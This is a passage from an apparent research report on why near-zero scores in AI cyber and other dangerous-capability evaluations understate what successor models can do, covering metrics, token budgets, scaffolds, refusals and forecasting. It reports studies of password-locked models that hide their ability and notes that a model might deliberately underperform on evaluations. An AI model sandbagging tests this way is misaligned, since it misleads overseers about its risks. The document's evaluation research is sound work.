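which is the 32-step formula with tokens in place of steps. The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about K(1 − e^(−L)), and this has no sharp bend. Take a five-token answer. As the probability per token goes from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

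"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy improved abruptly as model size increased, but the same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. When the models were tested on more questions, even the smaller ones had above-chance accuracy, so some of the zeros in the original graphs came only from small samples.

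The rest of their evidence came from other models. Most of BIG-Bench's metrics showed no emergent abilities in any model family. Changing the metric also removed the jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown on some tasks. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

Berti and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the smooth curves are drawn on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The BIG-Bench analysis counted a result as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median gap between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not qualify, because their ratio is only 8.5. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and the model answers 2,724, only one token may be wrong, but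 the answer is off by 7,000.

That last objection matters less for forecasting than for measuring skill. A metric that defines arithmetic poorly can still give useful warning if it rises early and full success follows. The objection about the logarithmic scale is more serious, because if one model scores 10% and the next scores 100%, anyone deciding what to do about the second model still faces a sudden jump.

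### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

The metric does not explain every jump, because some remain under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores rose above the level of guessing only after the loss reached about 2.2.

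Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same tipping point, and so did the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. The Brier score did fall before the tipping point, but the models weren't getting better at the questions. With four options, a model that confidently picks one at random averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, so a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident. The score fell below 0.75 only after the tipping point.

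Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the tipping point. Evaluators can't use the loss to predict where the next tipping point will be. Du and colleagues located theirs after training models on both sides of it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their mix of training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a further problem from work by Elhady and colleagues, in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in emergent abilities.

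The mix of training data can also produce a threshold. Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text (Berti and colleagues also describe these experiments). When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share it learned them, and the change was just as sharp when measured by loss. Changing the proportions of the data might therefore give a successor knowledge that its predecessor lacked, even if the two models are the same size.

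A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how the probability it gives the right answer compares with the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in calculating the score from these probabilities weakens its relationship with scale. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%. If its successor gives them 4% and 5%, the right answer has become twice as likely, but the successor still gets no credit. To predict when the score will change, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

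This partly reconciles the first Schaeffer paper with its critics. The underlying probability may improve smoothly while the score remains impossible to forecast from that probability alone. This also affects biology evaluations, many of which use multiple-choice questions.

### Luck in training

These graphs all show one or a few models at each size, but a model's abilities depend partly on the random numbers, or seed, with which its training begins. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested the effect of changing only the seed. According to Berti and colleagues, the study trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. The probability of learning the task rose smoothly with size. Any single series of models could still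 show a sudden jump or a gentle slope, depending on which models happened to succeed.

The two groups remained when the experimenters replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The two groups also appeared in exam-question results from 80 training runs with different seeds. These runs used open models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with their final layers reset.

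Developers usually train a frontier model once, and nobody has trained enough frontier models to know whether large models behave like these small ones. If they do, a score of zero may partly be bad luck, and a second training run of the same size could have produced a model that succeeds.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear abruptly, both during training and across model sizes, even when the metric is the probability of the correct token. The abrupt change came when models learned to attend to the right parts of the preceding text. The researchers could bring out an ability before it appeared naturally by intervening on a small set of attention heads, the components that do this. A model may therefore have most of what it needs for a task and still score zero on every output-based test. To detect this by intervening,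 an evaluator would have to know which components to change, and that is easiest to learn from a model that already has the ability.

### Where the dispute stands

In the largest study in favour of gradual change, summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard of open models. Scores on all twelve benchmarks changed continuously with model size, sometimes in waves, with no sharp transitions. The gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

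Sun and Wang's result can be consistent with sudden gains in individual model families. If each family acquires an ability suddenly but at its own size, the average over thousands of models will rise smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a similar explanation for why loss falls so evenly, a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that models learn separate skills abruptly and that the sum of very many such steps looks like a smooth curve. Sun and Wang's finding is useful for forecasting the field as a whole, but much less useful for predicting whether one developer's next model will pass one test.

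*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no graph of scores could settle whether an ability is emergent. They count an ability as emergent only if researchers can identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 catalogued abilities have not been tested against that standard.

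Almost all of this evidence comes from question-answering and arithmetic by models much smaller than today's. None of these experiments tested an agent on a long cyberattack. The 32-step calculation applies most directly to such attacks, whichever side is right about the rest.

### What each side implies for a score near zero

If the metric causes the jump in the pass rate, evaluators could have measured improvement before the jump by scoring individual steps. The success rate per step could have climbed from 80% to 90% while the pass rate stayed near zero. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented Schaeffer's paper as a reason to "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed", referring to the concern about unpredictable new abilities.

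That conclusion is too reassuring for dangerous capabilities. A warning helps only if someone measured the right quantity beforehand, and an all-or-nothing test that gave a zero did not measure it. The all-or-nothing outcome may also be the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is nearly right, but a virus assembled almost correctly may not replicate at all. In that case, the sudden change in the pass rate is a sudden change in the danger, even though the underlying skill grew slowly. In network attacks, partial success can do harm, because an intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen something valuable.

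Even a good smooth metric leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose evaluators predict that the next model will pass 96% of the steps in a 32-step task, and they are off by up to two percentage points either way. The completion rate could then be anything from 14% to 52%. The forecast would still be far more useful than the current model's score of zero.

If some sudden jumps in ability are real, scoring each step may give no warning before a model can complete the whole task. A model that lacks a necessary skill will stop at the same step in every attempt, and so may its successors, until one of them has the skill. Partial credit still shows how many of the other steps the model can do. If it reliably passes the other 31, the danger depends on whether a successor gains the one missing skill, and a developer should be much less reassured by its zero than by a zero from a model that fails every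 step.

Gradual change can also look sudden because evaluators get one data point per generation. If an ability develops over a tenfold increase in training, and the next model is trained ten times as much, evaluators see a failure followed by a success. Du and colleagues could see scores bend upwards because they tested their models every 43 billion tokens during training, which evaluators who test only finished models cannot do.

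Where attempts fail gives some indication of which case applies. Failures scattered over many steps suggest unreliability, which the next model will probably reduce moderately. If failures cluster in one place, as Claude Mythos Preview's did at "Cooling Tower", they suggest a missing skill, which the next model may or may not have.

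## How much of a zero comes from the test conditions

A model can fail a task it has the skill to do reliably because the evaluators stopped it too early, accepted only one answer, left out a tool that the task required, or used a version of the model that refuses such requests. Evaluators have sometimes turned a near-zero score into a high one by changing these conditions, without a better model.

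### Token budget

An agent that uses up its token budget fails even if it was on the right track. Across 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, though with a lot of variation. It ranged from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones on which models score zero. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so all of them would have scored zero on a test with a limit of 10 million.

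Small token budgets used to matter less, because models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped. This changed around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. On the same trend, that model would score about zero at 1 million.

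Time limits can have the same effect, and they don't affect all models equally. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra never did. In an extreme case described in *CAI* (2025), developers switched off their agent, CAI, after three hours in a hacking competition that ran for several days. It was in 22nd place at the time and finished 859th out of 8,129 teams.

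### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of inference compute budgets across several fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark included all 12. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on "The Last Ones" came from earlier AISI tests.

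The models had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on "The Last Ones". McFadyen and colleagues describe the budgets for the main benchmarks as 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When an attempt grew too long for a model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. On the main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five with feedback on whether each answer was right.

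| Benchmark | Subject | Highest usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
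| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because some evaluators already use large token budgets for them. But AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

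On HealthBench, a token budget 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This would make a zero from a low token budget less reliable on a cyber test than on a test of written advice. But the models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and still gained 12 points from extra tokens.

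McFadyen and colleagues give no average gain for the two cyber benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The scores from those tests are therefore not the highest the models could reach.

### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

Newer models often gain more from a larger token budget, especially on cyber tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between a model's release date and how much it gained from each tenfold increase in tokens. A value of 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam.

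A small token budget hides much of the progress on harder tasks, because those tasks tend to need more tokens. On all six benchmarks with more than one task, newer models could solve more of the tasks, and on three of those benchmarks, including the capture-the-flag tasks, the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks. Newer models also solved tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. Small budgets would have shown the improvement if it had come mainly from using fewer tokens.

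The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. At that ratio, a time horizon that seems to double every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one.

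A zero at a fixed budget is a poor guide to the successor because it doesn't show what the tested model could do with more tokens. Testing both models at the same small budget can also hide part of the difference between them. If both score zero at 2.5 million tokens, there appears to be no progress, even if only the newer model would succeed at 50 million. Raising the budget for the newer model alone can overstate progress, because some of the increase in score may come from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over the same wide range of budgets.

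Newer models tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens than older ones, so a test with a small token budget may eventually show successes, but later than a test with a large budget would.

### Submissions and feedback

A model that would get the answer right on its second submission scores zero if the test accepts only one. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and measured how much the success rate rose after the first submission.

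| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain when told whether each answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

These gains overlap with those from larger budgets, so the two can't be added together. The effect of feedback was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

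The attempts without feedback were scored leniently, since an attempt counted as a success if any submission was right, even though the model didn't know which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A person asking for medical advice has no answer key to check against, but a hacker can often see whether an attack worked, so a cyber test without feedback may be harder than the real task.

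Evaluators can also divide a budget among several attempts. Splitting it ten ways raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the mathematics and software benchmarks. Newer models gained less from this, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. More failures reduce the highest plausible success rate, but if evaluators shorten each attempt to fit in more of them, that reduced maximum applies only to short attempts.

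### Tools and scaffold

The clearest early evidence on scaffolds comes from InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Google DeepMind reported in early 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 using OpenAI models (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*).

Part of that difference came from the models, but Turtayev and colleagues also tested one model, GPT-4o, in several set-ups. With the original scaffold, it solved 26 of the 85 tasks when given one attempt at each and 43 when given ten. With an improved scaffold and five attempts, it solved 79. The improvements were simple. The agent could see everything it had done so far, had common hacking tools installed, wrote out its reasoning before each action, and had 30 turns instead of 10. Under the original limit, agents often found the flag but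 ran out of turns before they could submit it. Of the changes tested separately, undoing any one reduced the total by only three to eight tasks, so no single setting explains the low score.

Some of the gain may come from memorization. The agents occasionally produced flags from other tasks, which suggests that the models had seen some of the puzzles in training. Turtayev and colleagues could not rule this out but considered the improvement genuine. They also cite a case that began much closer to zero, a Meta test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. The reported success rate was 5%, and Google's Project Zero security team raised it to 100% by redesigning the agent.

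Palisade then asked outsiders to do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest with a $7,500 prize pool and 20 puzzles chosen so that AI would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and one of Palisade's own agents solved 14. The CAI team had worked on its scaffold for about 500 hours, but another entrant reached 19 after 17 hours of work. Palisade also reached 19 using Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding product, with a suitable prompt.

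At a second competition that month, the Claude Code agent solved only 5 of 62 challenges, and Palisade's two other agents solved 3 and 2. CAI solved 20 before its developers switched it off. Petrov and Volkov blame their scaffold, which could not properly interact with external machines. About two thirds of the challenges required this. The scaffold problem can't be the whole explanation, because about 20 challenges didn't involve external machines and Palisade's best agent solved only 5 in total. Still, someone who saw only Palisade's scores of 3 to 8% would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do at the time. By the end of the year, Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that CAI had captured 41 of 45 flags at another event.

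Newer scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. These did not give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. The largest gains in the earlier studies came from fixing set-ups that limited the model's performance, so there is less to gain when the scaffold already works well.

### Refusals

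A model that refuses a harmful request usually gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful requests based on US criminal law, examined why the small model Gemma-2B scored so low. The model refused between 63% and 92% of the time, depending on how the testers put the request. When it did answer, its responses were about as specific as those of larger models. Its low scores mainly reflected refusals, so they are weak evidence that a version that didn't refuse would also score low.

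Some refusals are also hard to recognise. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which analysed 2,390 conversations from a student cyber-defence competition, separates open refusals from generic advice that avoids useful detail. A grader who sees only the vague answer could easily mistake it for a lack of knowledge.

Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no refusal-based safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this as a way to make evaluations less likely to underestimate a model, along with giving it tools and making small changes to its weights. A model might also deliberately underperform, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that developers could then release it without adequate safeguards.

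### Further training on the task

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models whose true ability they knew. They trained each model to do well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the ability without the password.

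On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill that was already there. Poor demonstrations recovered less of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

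Evaluators who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely gave a right answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning is least reliable when the score is exactly zero, because there are no successes to strengthen.

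These were small models with artificially hidden abilities, which may be easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways. Expert demonstrations may also be unavailable for tasks that a model does better than its human testers. More recently, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reported that further training closed roughly 25 to 39% of the gap between open models and a frontier model on chemical-weapons tasks.

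### Elicitation measured in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute.

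"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It measures each technique's gain as the multiple of training compute that would produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. A 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks, a gain of more than 20. Choosing the best of 100 candidate answers with a trained checker had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but made each answer cost 200 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

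Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single one. Each gain also applies only to particular benchmarks. The techniques are several years old, and developers now build many of them into their models, so adding them again would probably help less. METR (2024) found early signs of this. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 after its initial training raised its score on agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further changes to prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant. Larger token budgets are an exception, since the newest models often gain the most from them.

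### Matching the conditions to the attacker

Heavy elicitation can also overstate the danger, because few criminals have a model without refusals, a team of engineers and an answer key. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study showed no significant improvement even with unfiltered models.

However, some test conditions that look expensive are cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. After ten failed attempts at $10 each, a success rate as high as 26% is still plausible, so the cost per success could be as low as $39. Effective scaffolds may also be easy to get, as Claude Code's result in the first contest showed.

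Whether a condition is realistic depends on who might use the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes evaluators as standing in for a human adversary. CSIS recommends asking what AI adds for each kind of actor, since some already have most of the skills and resources they need. These are reasonable matches:

| Actor | Version of the model | Budget and feedback | Tools and training |
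|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public chatbot | Released version with its safeguards | Ordinary subscription; little reliable feedback | Chat interface; no further training |
| Skilled criminal with paid access | Released version, including attempts to get round refusals | Large budgets, many attempts, feedback from the target | Public scaffolds and expert guidance; any fine-tuning the developer sells |
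| State or group that has the model's weights | Version without refusals | As much as the target is worth | Custom scaffold, expert team and further training |
| AI system acting without human help | Version that the developer uses internally | Budget of the longest jobs it runs | The tools and permissions it has at work |

If anyone can download a model's weights, criminals and even some novices can use a version without refusals. For people with moderate skills, evaluators can test the person and the model together. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did this in a 24-hour university contest, while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges.

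A zero in a test run with a state's resources is also reassuring about weaker attackers, but a zero with only a novice's resources is not evidence about a state. The test should also account for the resources attackers will have while people are relying on the result. Prices fall and good scaffolds spread, so next year's novice may have the budget and tools of today's skilled user.

### What a report must state

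Many published results leave out the information needed to interpret a zero. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 46% did not specify how many submissions they allowed. A report on a near-zero score should state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and how many failures were refusals;
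- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and the number of attempts at each task;
- how many answers the model could submit, and what feedback it received;
- which tools and scaffold it had, and whether the evaluators confirmed that the task was solvable with them;
- whether it had further training on similar tasks, and how good the demonstrations were;
- how the failed attempts ended.

How attempts ended shows whether the token budget was the problem. In the tests without feedback, about 34% of attempts at TerminalBench ran out of tokens, compared with 6% at FrontierMath, where models mostly began repeating the same answer. If many failed attempts ran out of tokens, the evaluators should raise the limit and test again.

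The report should also show how the score changes with the token budget. AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra tokens still allow a model to solve new tasks. This is difficult when every score is zero, because the first success might come just above the largest budget tested. In that case, evaluators can look at easier tasks of the same kind or at partial progress on the hard task. If those results are still improving at the largest budget, the zero may only mean that the test ended too soon.

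## How far a model moves between generations

To say anything about an untested successor, a forecaster needs to know how much models usually improve from one generation to the next. The pass rate on a single hard test can miss that improvement, so METR and the research group Epoch AI have each built a scale that covers many tests. A model that fails everything on one test can still be placed on such a scale.

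### METR's time horizon

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the curve is

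p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a task twice as long as its horizon, a model succeeds 33% of the time if b is 1 and 20% if b is 2.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true step could have been anywhere from almost nothing to a thirteenfold increase. METR had few tasks long enough to separate the best models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

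METR responded with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them for an update in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

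The pace of improvement has changed. Cotra describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

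The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that affects all the human times equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

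The closest equivalent for cyberattacks is UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI could not yet tell whether they marked the start of a new one.

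### From a 1% success rate to even odds

The odds formula converts these doubling times into a rough forecast. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99, so its odds must rise 99-fold to reach a 50% success rate. If b is 1, the horizon must also grow 99-fold, which takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, doublings. If b is 2, it takes half as many. The table applies AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months to several starting points, assuming that the 50% horizon doubles as fast as the 80% horizon.

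| Starting success rate | Doublings to reach 50%, b = 1 | Months | Doublings to reach 50%, b = 2 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 47 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 31 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 6% | 4.0 | 19 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 26% | 1.5 | 7 | 0.8 | 4 |

The last three starting points are the upper limits on the success rate after 300, 50 and 10 failures. Even with the flatter slope, a model that has failed ten times could be only about seven months from a 50% success rate. After 300 failures, the same calculation gives at least two and a half years.

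A model's 50% and 80% horizons determine the slope, b. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so b is log 4 divided by the log of the ratio between the two horizons. METR estimated horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which give a slope of almost exactly 1. On that evidence, 31 months is a better estimate than 16.

The 31-month estimate is still sensitive to the assumed doubling time. AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months would have given 53 months. AISI's trend was about 60% steeper when models had 50 million tokens, which would shorten the estimate to about 20 months.

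### Why one generation can achieve much more

Some steps between models match the trend. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks built by Irregular. Claude Mythos 5, released nine weeks later, succeeded 36.7% of the time. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.4, which is half a doubling if b is 1. At 4.7 months per doubling, the expected rise over nine weeks is slightly smaller.

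Other steps are far larger than the formula predicts. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate on Zero Energy was 1% and GPT-6 Astra's was 95%, a slope of 1 would imply almost 11 doublings between them. At AISI's pace, that many doublings would take more than four years, but the two models came out in the same year.

Much of this mismatch is probably because METR's slope describes an average over many tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve for a single task can therefore be much steeper than the average curve. With a slope of 8, chosen only for illustration, the success rate on a task would rise from 1% to 95% in 1.4 doublings, or about six months.

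The 31-month figure is thus a forecast of the average success rate across a large group of tasks. Models will go from always failing to always succeeding much sooner on some of those tasks and much later on others. A developer that relies on a zero from one cyber range is relying on a single task, and the average is a poor guide to when models will succeed at it.

The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this is wrong for short tasks. The study analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although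 both are tenfold increases. Today's cyber ranges take much longer than 30 minutes, so this mainly affects trends fitted to older models.

A forecaster also needs a horizon measured on the right kind of task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model's horizon on software tasks is not a reliable estimate of its horizon on virology tasks. And the formula does not account for a change of scaffold or for a new model suddenly acquiring a skill that earlier models lacked.

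### Epoch's capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks that have no human completion times. It gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores with the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This has the same form as METR's curve, with ability in place of the logarithm of the horizon. In the formula, no finite ability gives a score of exactly zero. A score of 0% therefore shows that the model's ability is well below the benchmark's difficulty, but not how far below, so its ability has to be estimated from its scores on easier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, so that test alone cannot rank them.

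The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Another Epoch analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A Globaia dashboard using Epoch's data shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174.

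A general index can miss a jump in one field, so Epoch AI built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the line predicted (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months).

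Several choices in the method affect this estimate. Some weaknesses in the ExploitGym benchmark cannot lead to a full attack, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score and checked that any cap from 50% upwards gave similar results. The index also left out one of the clearest changes from zero, because AISI did not publish the average number of steps that the index needed. Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Judged only on several older tests, where the best models were close to the maximum score, Mythos Preview looked much like GPT-5.5.

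The result applies much less to finding weaknesses than to building attacks. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported finding many more weaknesses, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

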